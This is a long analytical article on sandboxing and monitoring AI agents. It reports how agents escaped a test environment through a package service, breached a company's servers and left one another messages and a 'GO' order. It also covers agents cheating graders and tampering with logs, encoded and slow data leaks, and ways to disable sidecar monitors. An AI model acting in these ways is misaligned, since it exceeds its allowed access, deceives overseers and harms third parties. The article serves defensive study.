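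Encoding defeats most scans of what the model writes. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 126 scenarios in which an agent leaked data in disguised form. A detector that used only the output had an AUC of 0.518, barely better than chance, while one that used the model's internal activity reached 0.918. The second method needs access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model doesn't have. Its false-alarm rate on harmless encoding tasks also varied by model, from zero to 100%.

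Slow leaks are also hard to detect, because each turn reveals only a little. Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each containing four to eight small leaks. A scan for the exact secret caught none of the conversations, planted keys caught 6%, and a classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%. A monitor that kept a running total of the estimated leakage caught 90%, with no false blocks. The researchers call these results preliminary. The monitor missed short conversations that ended before the total reached its limit, and an attacker could reset the total by starting a new session. The test also covered only the agent's written replies and excluded the arguments of its tool calls, where the support agent's leaks would mostly occur.

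The last row of the table is the hardest case because nothing is wrong with the data itself. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that looked for suspicious sequences of operations. In practice, it flagged every session in which the agent recalled something from memory and then sent an email. A theft can follow that sequence, but so can an agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to its team. The detector flagged 24.7% of harmless sessions when recall was optional and 57.6% when the task required it. The theft and the harmless task differed only in the recipient, which the detector ignored by design.

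Sensitive content is also a poor warning sign when legitimate work is full of it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites data on seven million workers from the security company Cyberhaven, which classes 34.8% of what they submit to AI tools as sensitive. The data covers people rather than agents, but a filter that flagged every sensitive item would be just as useless for the support agent, whose replies nearly all contain someone's order details. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore argues that the important question is whether the agent should have read the data or contacted the server at all. A filter can't determine that from the message alone. The shop's filter would also need information on who owns the record, who will receive it and which ticket it is for.

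### Few measurements, and none of commercial products

No public test appears to report how often a commercial DLP product catches leaks in live agent traffic, or how often it blocks legitimate traffic. The available figures come from laboratory tests, mostly with small models or artificial data.

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing allowlists with content filters. An agent running on a small open model summarised web pages that contained planted instructions, while a server recorded what reached the attacker. Requests arrived in 423 of 480 runs, and in 95% of those the agent's written answer looked harmless. The researchers then tested each defence in 30 runs. The allowlist blocked every attempt, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's domain that was clearly off the list. The result confirms that allowlists block unlisted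 domains, but the test did not cover leaks through approved addresses or relays.

Lan and colleagues' DLP results are difficult to interpret, and neither filter they tested has a usable catch rate. Without defences, the agent tried to send the secret in every run. A keyword filter fired in only 23.3% of runs, yet no data reached the server in the other runs either. They suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret, but a reformatted secret should have passed the filter and reached the server. With a filter for random-looking strings, they recorded no attempts and inferred that the model was avoiding such strings. That is odd, because the filter acts only after the model has written its request.

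In the same study, splitting secrets across several requests reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%. Splitting also made the attack less reliable: something reached the attacker in about 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when the secret was sent whole. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study reports a lower figure for the first three requests than for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition. The direction is still plausible and matches what happened to the single-turn scanners in the slow-leak test.

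A network filter can do much more when it can decrypt traffic. *Network-Level Guardrails against Supply-Chain Vulnerabilities in Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a detector that looks for compromised tools in an agent's network traffic. Without decryption, the detector wrongly flagged 89.7% of harmless cases, because the agent's normal calls to models and tools looked just like encrypted theft. A sidecar that doesn't terminate TLS can enforce an allowlist, but it has little basis for judging the traffic that the list permits.

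### How much can still get out

A better test would measure what the attacker receives instead of counting what the filter flags. Metere does this by hiding known data in outgoing messages, running them through a filter that rewrites or delays them, and calculating how many bits a receiver can still recover. In a test with 15 ways of hiding data, the filter reduced the recoverable amount to zero for all but one, where it only limited the amount. Metere chose the 15 methods himself, so an attacker may know others. His design also gives each destination an allowance that suspicious content uses up and that refills at a fixed rate. When the allowance runs out, the filter delays or cancels further messages.

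Whether a slow leak matters depends on how many bits the attacker needs, which is why the two sides are often arguing about different cases. A 16-digit card number has 15 free digits, because the last one is a checksum, so it contains log₂(10¹⁵), or about 50 bits. If the shop's agent could hide one bit in each reply, an attacker who opened three tickets a day would have the number in 17 days. The same channel would be far too slow for stealing the whole customer table.

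To settle the dispute, researchers would need to run agents on real work for several weeks and mix in leaks that use the same tools, destinations and formats as legitimate requests. The attackers would know how the filter worked and could spread a theft over many sessions and accounts. The researchers would compare an allowlist alone, an allowlist with rules on accounts and functions, and both of these with DLP and a running total added. They would report how much data the attackers recovered per day and what share of legitimate requests the filter blocked under each set-up.

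The acceptable amount of leakage would depend on the secret. At a limit of five bits a day, leaking the shop's whole table of 200,000 customers, at 100 bits per customer, would take about 11,000 years, but leaking a card number would take ten days.

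## Do the sandbox and its sidecar hold against the agent itself?

Most sandbox and sidecar designs assume an outside attacker who needs the AI agent to follow hostile text, such as the thief who extracts a card number from the online shop bit by bit. In 2026, however, capable agents got past their boundaries without an outsider directing them, because something on the other side would help them finish a task.

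### When no attacker is involved

In theory, the strictest designs already cover this case. Podala Narasimha's threat model lets an attacker choose every tool call, and a network rule works the same way whether the attacker or the agent chose the call. But an injection detector doesn't help, because there is no hostile text to detect. Limits on how many tickets a customer can open don't help either, because an agent with a shell can probe its sandbox for weaknesses hundreds of times during one task.

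OpenAI says earlier models stopped at a sandbox limit and returned to the user, but one of its newer models often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The company attributes this to the same persistence that lets the model work towards a goal for a long time.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations. Moody (2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. He also describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki as a message board for solving tasks, and imitated its administrator's name in some edits. Moody considers calling such agents "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The best-documented case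 partly supports this view, because it began as cheating on a test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report gives enough detail to follow what each control did.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure its models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber work in its products and relied on isolation instead. Each run had its own container, and separate controls governed the network, so an agent could have a shell without a direct connection to the internet. Many tasks need software packages, so OpenAI let agents use its self-hosted copy of Artifactory, a third-party package service that could fetch packages from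 outside for them.

This setup left the agents only one way out, through the package service, which had the internet connection they lacked. Agents exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to leave messages there for one another, because the service accepted the same shared credentials from many runs and kept files between them.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What controls and staff did |
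|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of the activity around this time, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service and probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the intrusion, revoked credentials and rebuilt the service; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
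| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt service | No response until 19 July |
| 9 July | Took full control of the virtual machine around a sandbox | Outbound rules blocked a direct connection, but not the route through the package service |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and copied private data | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert at 12:03 led staff to begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |

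On 27 June the monitor raised an alert, but responders made the wrong decision about it. They traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and as a route into the network, yet the run continued. Responders already had most of the facts, so a more sensitive monitor would have added little to what they knew.

The repair on 5 and 6 July closed the flaw responders had found but left the service in place. Less than two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw and went undetected for 11 days. During that time, Hugging Face published its disclosure. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Investigators did not connect the breach with OpenAI's own agents until 20 July.

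That day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment and at first denied all of them outbound network access. It also cut off the package service and later removed it from the environment. The microVM addresses the agents' escapes from their containers, but removing the service matters more for the breach, because the route to the internet and the message board ran through it. By 25 July OpenAI had also stopped all training and use of the research model that drove most of the intrusion.

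### Impossible tasks and messages from other agents

The agents were stuck on tasks that were mostly beyond any OpenAI model so far. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to find the board and join in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies a cause in training, where models sometimes earned rewards for finding another way when the intended tools were missing or broken. Such rewards can reinforce the habit.

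The intrusion didn't improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already got the correct answer by cheating. From what they had read about the test online, they concluded that the grader would also check how they got the answer, which OpenAI's version didn't do, so they kept looking for a proper solution at Hugging Face.

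Several agents recognised that they were attacking a real company, and some left the message board for that reason. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. The message worked just like an indirect prompt injection, although no outsider had written it.

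In a passage that Willison quotes from *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Green (2026) notes that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. If email, Slack or shared documents replaced the cache, he writes, the result would be "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A sandbox around each agent doesn't prevent this when all the agents can read and write the same store. The shop should therefore treat notes that one agent leaves for another as untrusted text, even though its own software wrote them.

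The figures on unsolved tasks also suggest that the shop's agent should have an approved way to hand staff any ticket it can't resolve, such as a demand for a refund that no tool can issue. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible. The shop can't retrain a rented model, but it can easily add a tool that passes tickets to staff.

### How much of the failure was avoidable

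The July incident may show bad engineering more than a limit of sandboxes. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, argues this in The Stack's *openai predicted hugging face attack*, calling the agents' access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary". The same article cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about its training approach after models escaped their environments in earlier tests. Green points out that OpenAI rebuilt the package service without patching a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Agents used a public kernel flaw to take over a machine on 19 July.

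OpenAI's follow-up tests give this reading some support. The agents in the incident ran without the system prompts, reviewers and classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with its production harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. The company also replayed part of the incident through its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In each replayed run, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI describes both results as preliminary.

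A hundredfold reduction is large, but its value depends on the number of runs. Suppose that one run in ten would tamper with infrastructure under the research set-up, and one in a thousand under the production set-up. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one such run in a single pass through ExploitGym's 898 tasks is still

1 − 0.999⁸⁹⁸ ≈ 59%.

One escape may be enough, because the agent that finds a way out can tell the others. The reduction is reassuring for the shop, whose agent handles 400 routine tickets a day and has no shell, but much less so for a laboratory that runs millions of attempts at hard problems.

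OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors in its review, so the result probably overstates how well they work. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody stopped the run on 27 June.

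The other reading is that any boundary made of software will eventually fail against an agent that can find flaws nobody knew about. Patching couldn't have closed the flaws in the package service, because its developer didn't know of them. Evidence from elsewhere points the same way:

- The UK AI Security Institute has a benchmark for container escapes, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite work in which agents got out of containers through misconfigurations and software bugs.
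- Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the finding of the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a model with strong cyber skills.
- Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, reports on research by Pillar Security in which an agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later acted on.

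OpenAI's advice to operators, which fits either reading, is to assume that models may find new flaws and may attack the controls themselves, and to protect each security objective with several overlapping, independent controls.

Making the layers independent is harder than it sounds. The research environment had a virtual machine and a separate outbound filter, and on 9 July the filter held after the virtual machine had failed. But the filter and every other layer made an exception for the package service. Operators should list the exceptions their layers share as well as counting the layers, because a single flaw in a shared exception lets an agent past all of them.

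### The sidecar as a target

A monitor can restrain an agent only while the agent can't control the monitor. This is hard to ensure with a sidecar, because it may share a pod, kernel and credentials with the agent.

If the sidecar keeps its rules in a directory that the agent can write to, or accepts changes from any program in the pod, the agent can loosen the rules without having to defeat any protection. Both containers also normally run under the same Kubernetes service account, so the agent may also get any permission that the operator grants to the sidecar. Careful configuration can fix these problems.

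If the sandbox and its sidecar share a kernel, configuration can't remove the risk that creates. A program that controls the kernel can stop the sidecar's process, read its memory or show it false data. On 19 July the agents went from a container to full control of the machine running it, so any monitor that depended on that machine's kernel was no longer reliable.

Stolen credentials give an agent the furthest reach, because they can expose a monitor on a different machine. Earlier that day, before they took over the machine, agents had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. The tool had raised the alarm two hours and forty minutes before that. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to silence the tool with the stolen credentials, but the agents might have been able to try if they had found them before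 the alarm.

Accounts differ on how far agents have interfered with records. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader, but no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. Abdollahi and colleagues write that later audits found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. They may be describing different logs. Either way, agents have tried to tamper with logs, so operators should keep a copy of each log out of the agent's reach.

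Like OpenAI's package service, a proxy sidecar reads whatever the agent sends and has an internet connection that the agent lacks. If it terminates TLS and adds credentials, it also holds the secrets that the operator was trying to keep from the agent. A flaw in the proxy would give the agent both the connection and any secrets the proxy holds. OpenAI could remove its package service, but the shop's agent still needs some way to communicate. The shop can at least keep the proxy simple, give it its own account and run it in a separate virtual machine. It can also send log entries elsewhere as they occur and raise an alarm if the monitor goes silent.

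### Airlock: a guard in a separate confidential machine

Abdollahi and colleagues, of Imperial College London and Microsoft, designed Airlock (November 2026) for cases where an agent has already escaped its container and taken over the kernel beneath it. They don't trust the host either, so Airlock uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host. It adapts NVIDIA's OpenShell as follows.

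1. The agent and its tools run in one confidential machine, called the workload. OpenShell's supervisor runs in a second, the Airlock machine, along with the policies, the credentials and the log.

2. The workload has two usable connections to the outside, one for network traffic and one for files. The Airlock machine serves both.

3. The supervisor checks requests and adds credentials as it does in ordinary OpenShell, and the Airlock machine logs every file and network operation it serves.

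4. Firmware beneath both machines permits shared memory and signals only between this pair. An agent with full control of its own kernel therefore can't give itself another connection, and the host can't read or alter what passes between the two.

5. The Airlock machine anchors its log in an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine itself, anyone who consults the ledger can detect changes to the earlier records.

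Before trusting the two machines, an operator can check a signed measurement of the software each one started with, a process called attestation. This cannot show that the software is still sound or that the agent is well behaved. Even if the agent reaches the network without passing through the Airlock machine, it has none of the user's credentials, because these never enter the workload.

The extra separation slows data transfer. Throughput over Airlock's sockets was 51–70% lower than over a connection between two programs in the same virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. It would barely affect an agent that sends short requests and waits for a model, but it would noticeably slow one that moves large datasets. The measurements come from a development board that approximates the intended Arm hardware, so the figures for a finished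 product may differ. Versions for AMD and Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

Airlock reduces the amount of software that has to work correctly, but it still relies on sound hardware and firmware. The Airlock machine's own kernel, policy engines and device software must also handle hostile requests from the workload without error. The agent might also signal to an accomplice on the host through the timing of its actions or its use of shared hardware. The design reduces these hidden channels but does not eliminate them.

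The most important exclusion is the misuse of authorised services. If Airlock had been in place in July, its policy and log would have survived when an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox. But OpenAI had approved the package service, so the Airlock machine would have passed well-formed requests to it, and the flaws in the service would still have let the agents out. The log would have given investigators a better record.

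CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, illustrates the same distinction with an agent that managed gym reservations. The agent's permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. Isolating the sidecar from the agent, however strongly, can't supply the missing check on whose reservation is being changed.

### OpenAI's controls since July

In August OpenAI announced stricter isolation and round-the-clock alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which reverses the presumption of 27 June. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* also reports that some of OpenAI's training was paused for two weeks.

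On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in DNS filtering much like the one in Docker Sandboxes. Green writes that the agent used DNS to consult a remote chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training again, and Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) concludes that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient.

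This second escape makes it less likely that careless engineering alone explains the July escape. By September, OpenAI had every reason to be careful and had spent two months rebuilding its defences. The escape shows that it is hard even for a well-funded team to find every gap before its own model does. It doesn't prove that no boundary can hold, because a complete DNS filter is still ordinary engineering.

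OpenAI then removed live internet access from frontier training instead of trying to filter it, Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" with several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack these defences, and the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI resumed training after strengthening the defences.

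The most recent account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026. It divides the controls into three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the main details of the research stage. Models are trained offline, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A separate mechanism can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

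The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. On 19 July staff took more than five and a half hours after the alert to stop the first runs, and on 27 June nobody gave the order. The automatic stop is the more important change because it requires no human decision when a model reaches the internet. An agent that only leaves notes for other agents would not trigger it, so OpenAI still depends on people and other monitors to catch that.

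Going offline removes the approved destinations that agents misused in July, but most businesses can't do the same. A model in training can use stored copies of web pages and packages, but the shop's agent always needs at least one live connection to read current tracking pages and answer customers.

### Evidence that could decide whether a boundary holds

In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI regards that as an aspiration for now. A safety case for a sandbox would need escape rates, which are hard to establish when escapes are rare.

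If a tester sees no escapes in n independent runs, the true escape rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3/n.

A thousand runs without an escape would therefore still be consistent with an escape rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 escapes in a million runs. Testing each layer separately can lower that bound. The tester could give the agent full control of its virtual machine and see whether the network boundary still holds, then restore the virtual machine, remove the network boundary and see whether the virtual machine holds. If each layer held in a thousand runs and their failures were independent, the bound for both failing together would be 0.003 × 0.003, or about nine escapes in a million runs. The package service would have invalidated that calculation because both layers trusted it, so the tester also has to look for anything else they both trust.

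The runs should resemble the conditions in which agents have escaped, with unsolvable tasks, long reasoning budgets, many agents working at once and every approved service switched on. Some agents should receive orders to escape, as OpenAI's red-teaming agents did, to measure what a model can do, while the rest get only the ordinary task, to measure what it does unprompted. Even if no agent escapes, the runs would need repeating whenever the model or the environment changes.

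The test should also cover staff. An unannounced drill in which an agent actually crosses an internal boundary would show how long people take to notice, decide what to do and stop it. The testers should compare the monitor's log with a record kept on a separate system that the agent can't reach, because the log of a compromised monitor may show no problem.

Outsiders should run at least some of these tests. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in the July incident, but only after the breach. If a sandbox with its exceptions open resisted a strong new model for months while outsiders attacked it, that would be good evidence that the July and September failures were due to particular designs. If outside testers kept finding a new way out after each repair, operators would have to plan for regular escapes and judge a design by how little an agent can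 do in the minutes before someone stops it.

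## What do the controls cost, and do people keep them on?

A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Interruptions, delays and lost work can lead people to switch off a control, which then provides no protection.

Advocates of strict containment think it saves effort. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, argues that an agent with firm limits on files and network access can run most commands without asking, which gives users both security and autonomy. Critics expect the limits to interfere with ordinary work until people loosen them or turn them off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also from Anthropic, supports the critics. It calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to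 configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

### What people do with permission prompts

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Neither figure measures how many approvals were mistakes, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but they may do so because they dislike a plan rather than because it is dangerous.

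People's settings are stronger evidence that they tire of prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allow any shell command, and another 43% allow a whole interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

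Some of these users still supervise the agent by interrupting it while it works. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic doubts that this supervision will be enough as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers, who had little to lose. But the low stakes don't explain the decline, because they were the same throughout each session.

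### What the 84% measures

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This supports the claim that containment lets agents work more autonomously, and it may also reduce fatigue from answering prompts. At that rate, a session that would have produced 50 prompts would produce eight, which might keep users in the early stage, when they pay more attention.

The figure measures interruptions, not harm prevented, and excludes the time people spent configuring the sandbox. Anthropic's staff also know the product unusually well. Outside users had to turn the sandbox on themselves, and Anthropic didn't report in its announcement how many did or how many later turned it off.

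### The automatic reviewer

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. File reads and edits inside the project skip this review, but shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go through it. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results, which may contain injections, or the agent's explanations, which may be persuasive but wrong. A quick first stage answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons before deciding.

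The often-quoted 83% catch rate comes from 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewer missed about nine of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it excludes any that nobody noticed.

Anthropic also measured how the second stage trades safety for convenience:

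| Version of the reviewer | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 | Overeager actions missed, of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Blocking 8.5% of harmless calls would interrupt a long task repeatedly, so Anthropic accepted that more dangerous calls would get through. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

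Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 requests whose aim is clear but whose scope or risk is not. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) used the same requests to test the reviewers in three coding agents and found the improvement its title describes.

The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, far more than the paid testers did. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their quick checks of everything it allowed would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%. But Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

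Evidence from real use is less conclusive. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relies on a model's grading of the harm.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the same family of models ran without it, so the reviewer had almost nothing to prevent. A reviewer's effect is clearer in the test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer in Codex. The attacks were a fixed set developed against an older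 Claude model, so these rates don't show how often an attacker who adapted to either reviewer could succeed.

A reviewer that reads only the command can also miss what the command does. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files in one folder and source code in another, depending on a script it calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox that it can restore to its previous state. A model then reviews the command's effects, and Caper keeps or undoes them. On tasks where a tool contained hidden harmful behaviour, 7.8% ended in harm under Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

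One of the six systems was auto mode with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. Caper also has to switch off outbound network access, because it can't undo an email or an upload.

### Red Hat's two sandboxes

In Red Hat's July 2026 benchmark, Kata stopped a kernel exploit and OpenShell stopped a data leak. Only the pod with both layers stopped both. The three pods were otherwise identical, with the same container image, coding agent and model, and ran on OpenShift, Red Hat's Kubernetes platform.

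To test the leak, Red Hat ran the harmful command without the model, assuming that an injection had already succeeded. After the exploit, the engineers started a fresh container from the same image on the same machine and checked whether a marker file had changed. With OpenShell alone, the file had changed, even though all of OpenShell's restrictions were active. Red Hat notes that a stricter system-call filter would have fixed this, but blocking the kernel feature involved would also break ordinary encryption software.

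Red Hat sells the Kata-based product, OpenShift sandboxed containers, and has since included OpenShell in its AI platform as a developer preview. It therefore has a commercial interest in the finding that customers need both, but it published its scripts and configuration, so others can repeat the test.

The benchmark doesn't report overhead. Red Hat (2026) says the two layers don't interfere with each other, but this refers to how they function, and neither of its two articles reports added delay, memory use or start-up time. *Caging the Agents* independently measured a few milliseconds per connection for gVisor, but an operator can't use that figure to work out the overhead of Kata or of the two layers together.

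Podala Narasimha collects some practical limits from cloud providers' documentation. Google keeps sandboxes ready so that an agent can get one in under a second. Microsoft charges extra for filtering traffic by host name and warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. The online shop's support agent, with 400 tickets a day, would never come close to that limit, so its operator would notice the bill and the configuration work before any slowdown.

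### Work lost to false alarms

Prompt-injection detectors can cost far more in unfinished work than in computing time. Nasr and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that agents completed with each detector in place:

| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 77% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 61% |
| MELON | 58% | 66% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 54% |
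| Protect AI | 39% | 42% |

Protect AI's classifier and PIGuard each kept the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent from finishing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete. PromptGuard had almost no effect on task completion, but it also stopped very few adaptive attacks. GPT-5 Mini scored higher with PromptGuard than without it, which suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

These are completion rates, which differ from false-alarm rates because one false alarm can ruin a task with many steps, while another may only remove text that the agent didn't need. In some scenarios, Protect AI's classifier wrongly flagged the secret that the attacker wanted as an attack and removed it. In Li and Liu's comparison, detectors wrongly flagged between about 9% and 73% of ordinary text. Because attacks are rare in real traffic, even a much lower rate can mean that most alerts are false.

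How much a control disrupts the agent's work depends largely on what happens after an alert. In Claude Code's auto mode, the detector adds a warning to a suspicious tool result and lets the agent continue. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to take over. The shop's agent could likewise keep reading after an alert while its next email is held for staff to review.

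### The delay from inline checks

In Li and Liu's tests, small classifiers took about 15 milliseconds per check, a hosted service took 710 milliseconds, and a general-purpose model took almost eight seconds. Wu and colleagues report that automatically approving commands took a median of 3.2 seconds, and that their sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

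Whether such delays matter depends on who is waiting. If the support agent reads five tool results per ticket, a small classifier adds less than a tenth of a second. Three approvals at 3.2 seconds each would add about ten seconds, which a customer waiting for an email wouldn't notice. At the same rate, a coding agent that needed approval for each of 200 commands would spend more than ten minutes on approvals. Anthropic's two-stage design uses slow reasoning only for the few actions that need it. In its published accounts, Anthropic mentions a small number of extra tokens per tool call but doesn't give the delay.

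### When the sidecar fails

If the support agent's sidecar crashes, the shop can stop the agent's traffic (failing closed), which protects customer records but delays replies. It can instead let the traffic pass unchecked (failing open), which keeps the service running but gives an attacker a reason to crash the sidecar.

When controls fail closed, each added control causes more delays. The shop handles 146,000 tickets a year. If the sidecar works 99.9% of the time, its failures would delay about 146 of them. Five such controls in a row, failing independently, would delay about 730. Those delays are tolerable for a shop but might not be for an agent that responds to emergencies.

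Some controls fail closed by design. If the proxy holds the credentials and is the only way out of the sandbox, the agent can't reach anything outside when the proxy stops. A monitor that only observes fails open, because the agent doesn't depend on it. For other controls, a setting determines whether they fail open or closed. Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing* recommends a setting that prevents Claude Code from starting when its sandbox is unavailable, since commands might otherwise run unprotected without anyone noticing.

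The shop can handle each control's failure differently. If the injection detector fails, the agent could keep reading tickets and drafting replies while staff review everything before it is sent. If the DLP scanner fails, emails could wait in a queue. The proxy and the database's permission check should fail closed, because no other control does their job.

A fail-closed design also needs a way to report faults. After Anthropic moved Claude Cowork's agent loop out of the virtual machine, the agent could still answer the user and help diagnose the problem when the machine failed to start. The shop could get the same benefit if its harness passed tickets to staff over a route that doesn't depend on the sidecar.

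### What isolation hides from security staff

Many companies run endpoint detection software on their computers to watch for suspicious programs, file changes and connections. This software can't detect what the agent does inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Some companies' compliance rules require them to be able to see such activity, so stronger isolation can make a product harder for them to approve.

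The event logs Anthropic offers instead don't let administrators intervene in real time. Anthropic also found tool servers harder to audit inside the virtual machine, which was one reason it moved them out.

The shop would face the same trade-off if it moved its support agent from an ordinary container to Kata. It could run a monitor inside the virtual machine, but an attacker who took over the guest kernel could disable the monitor.

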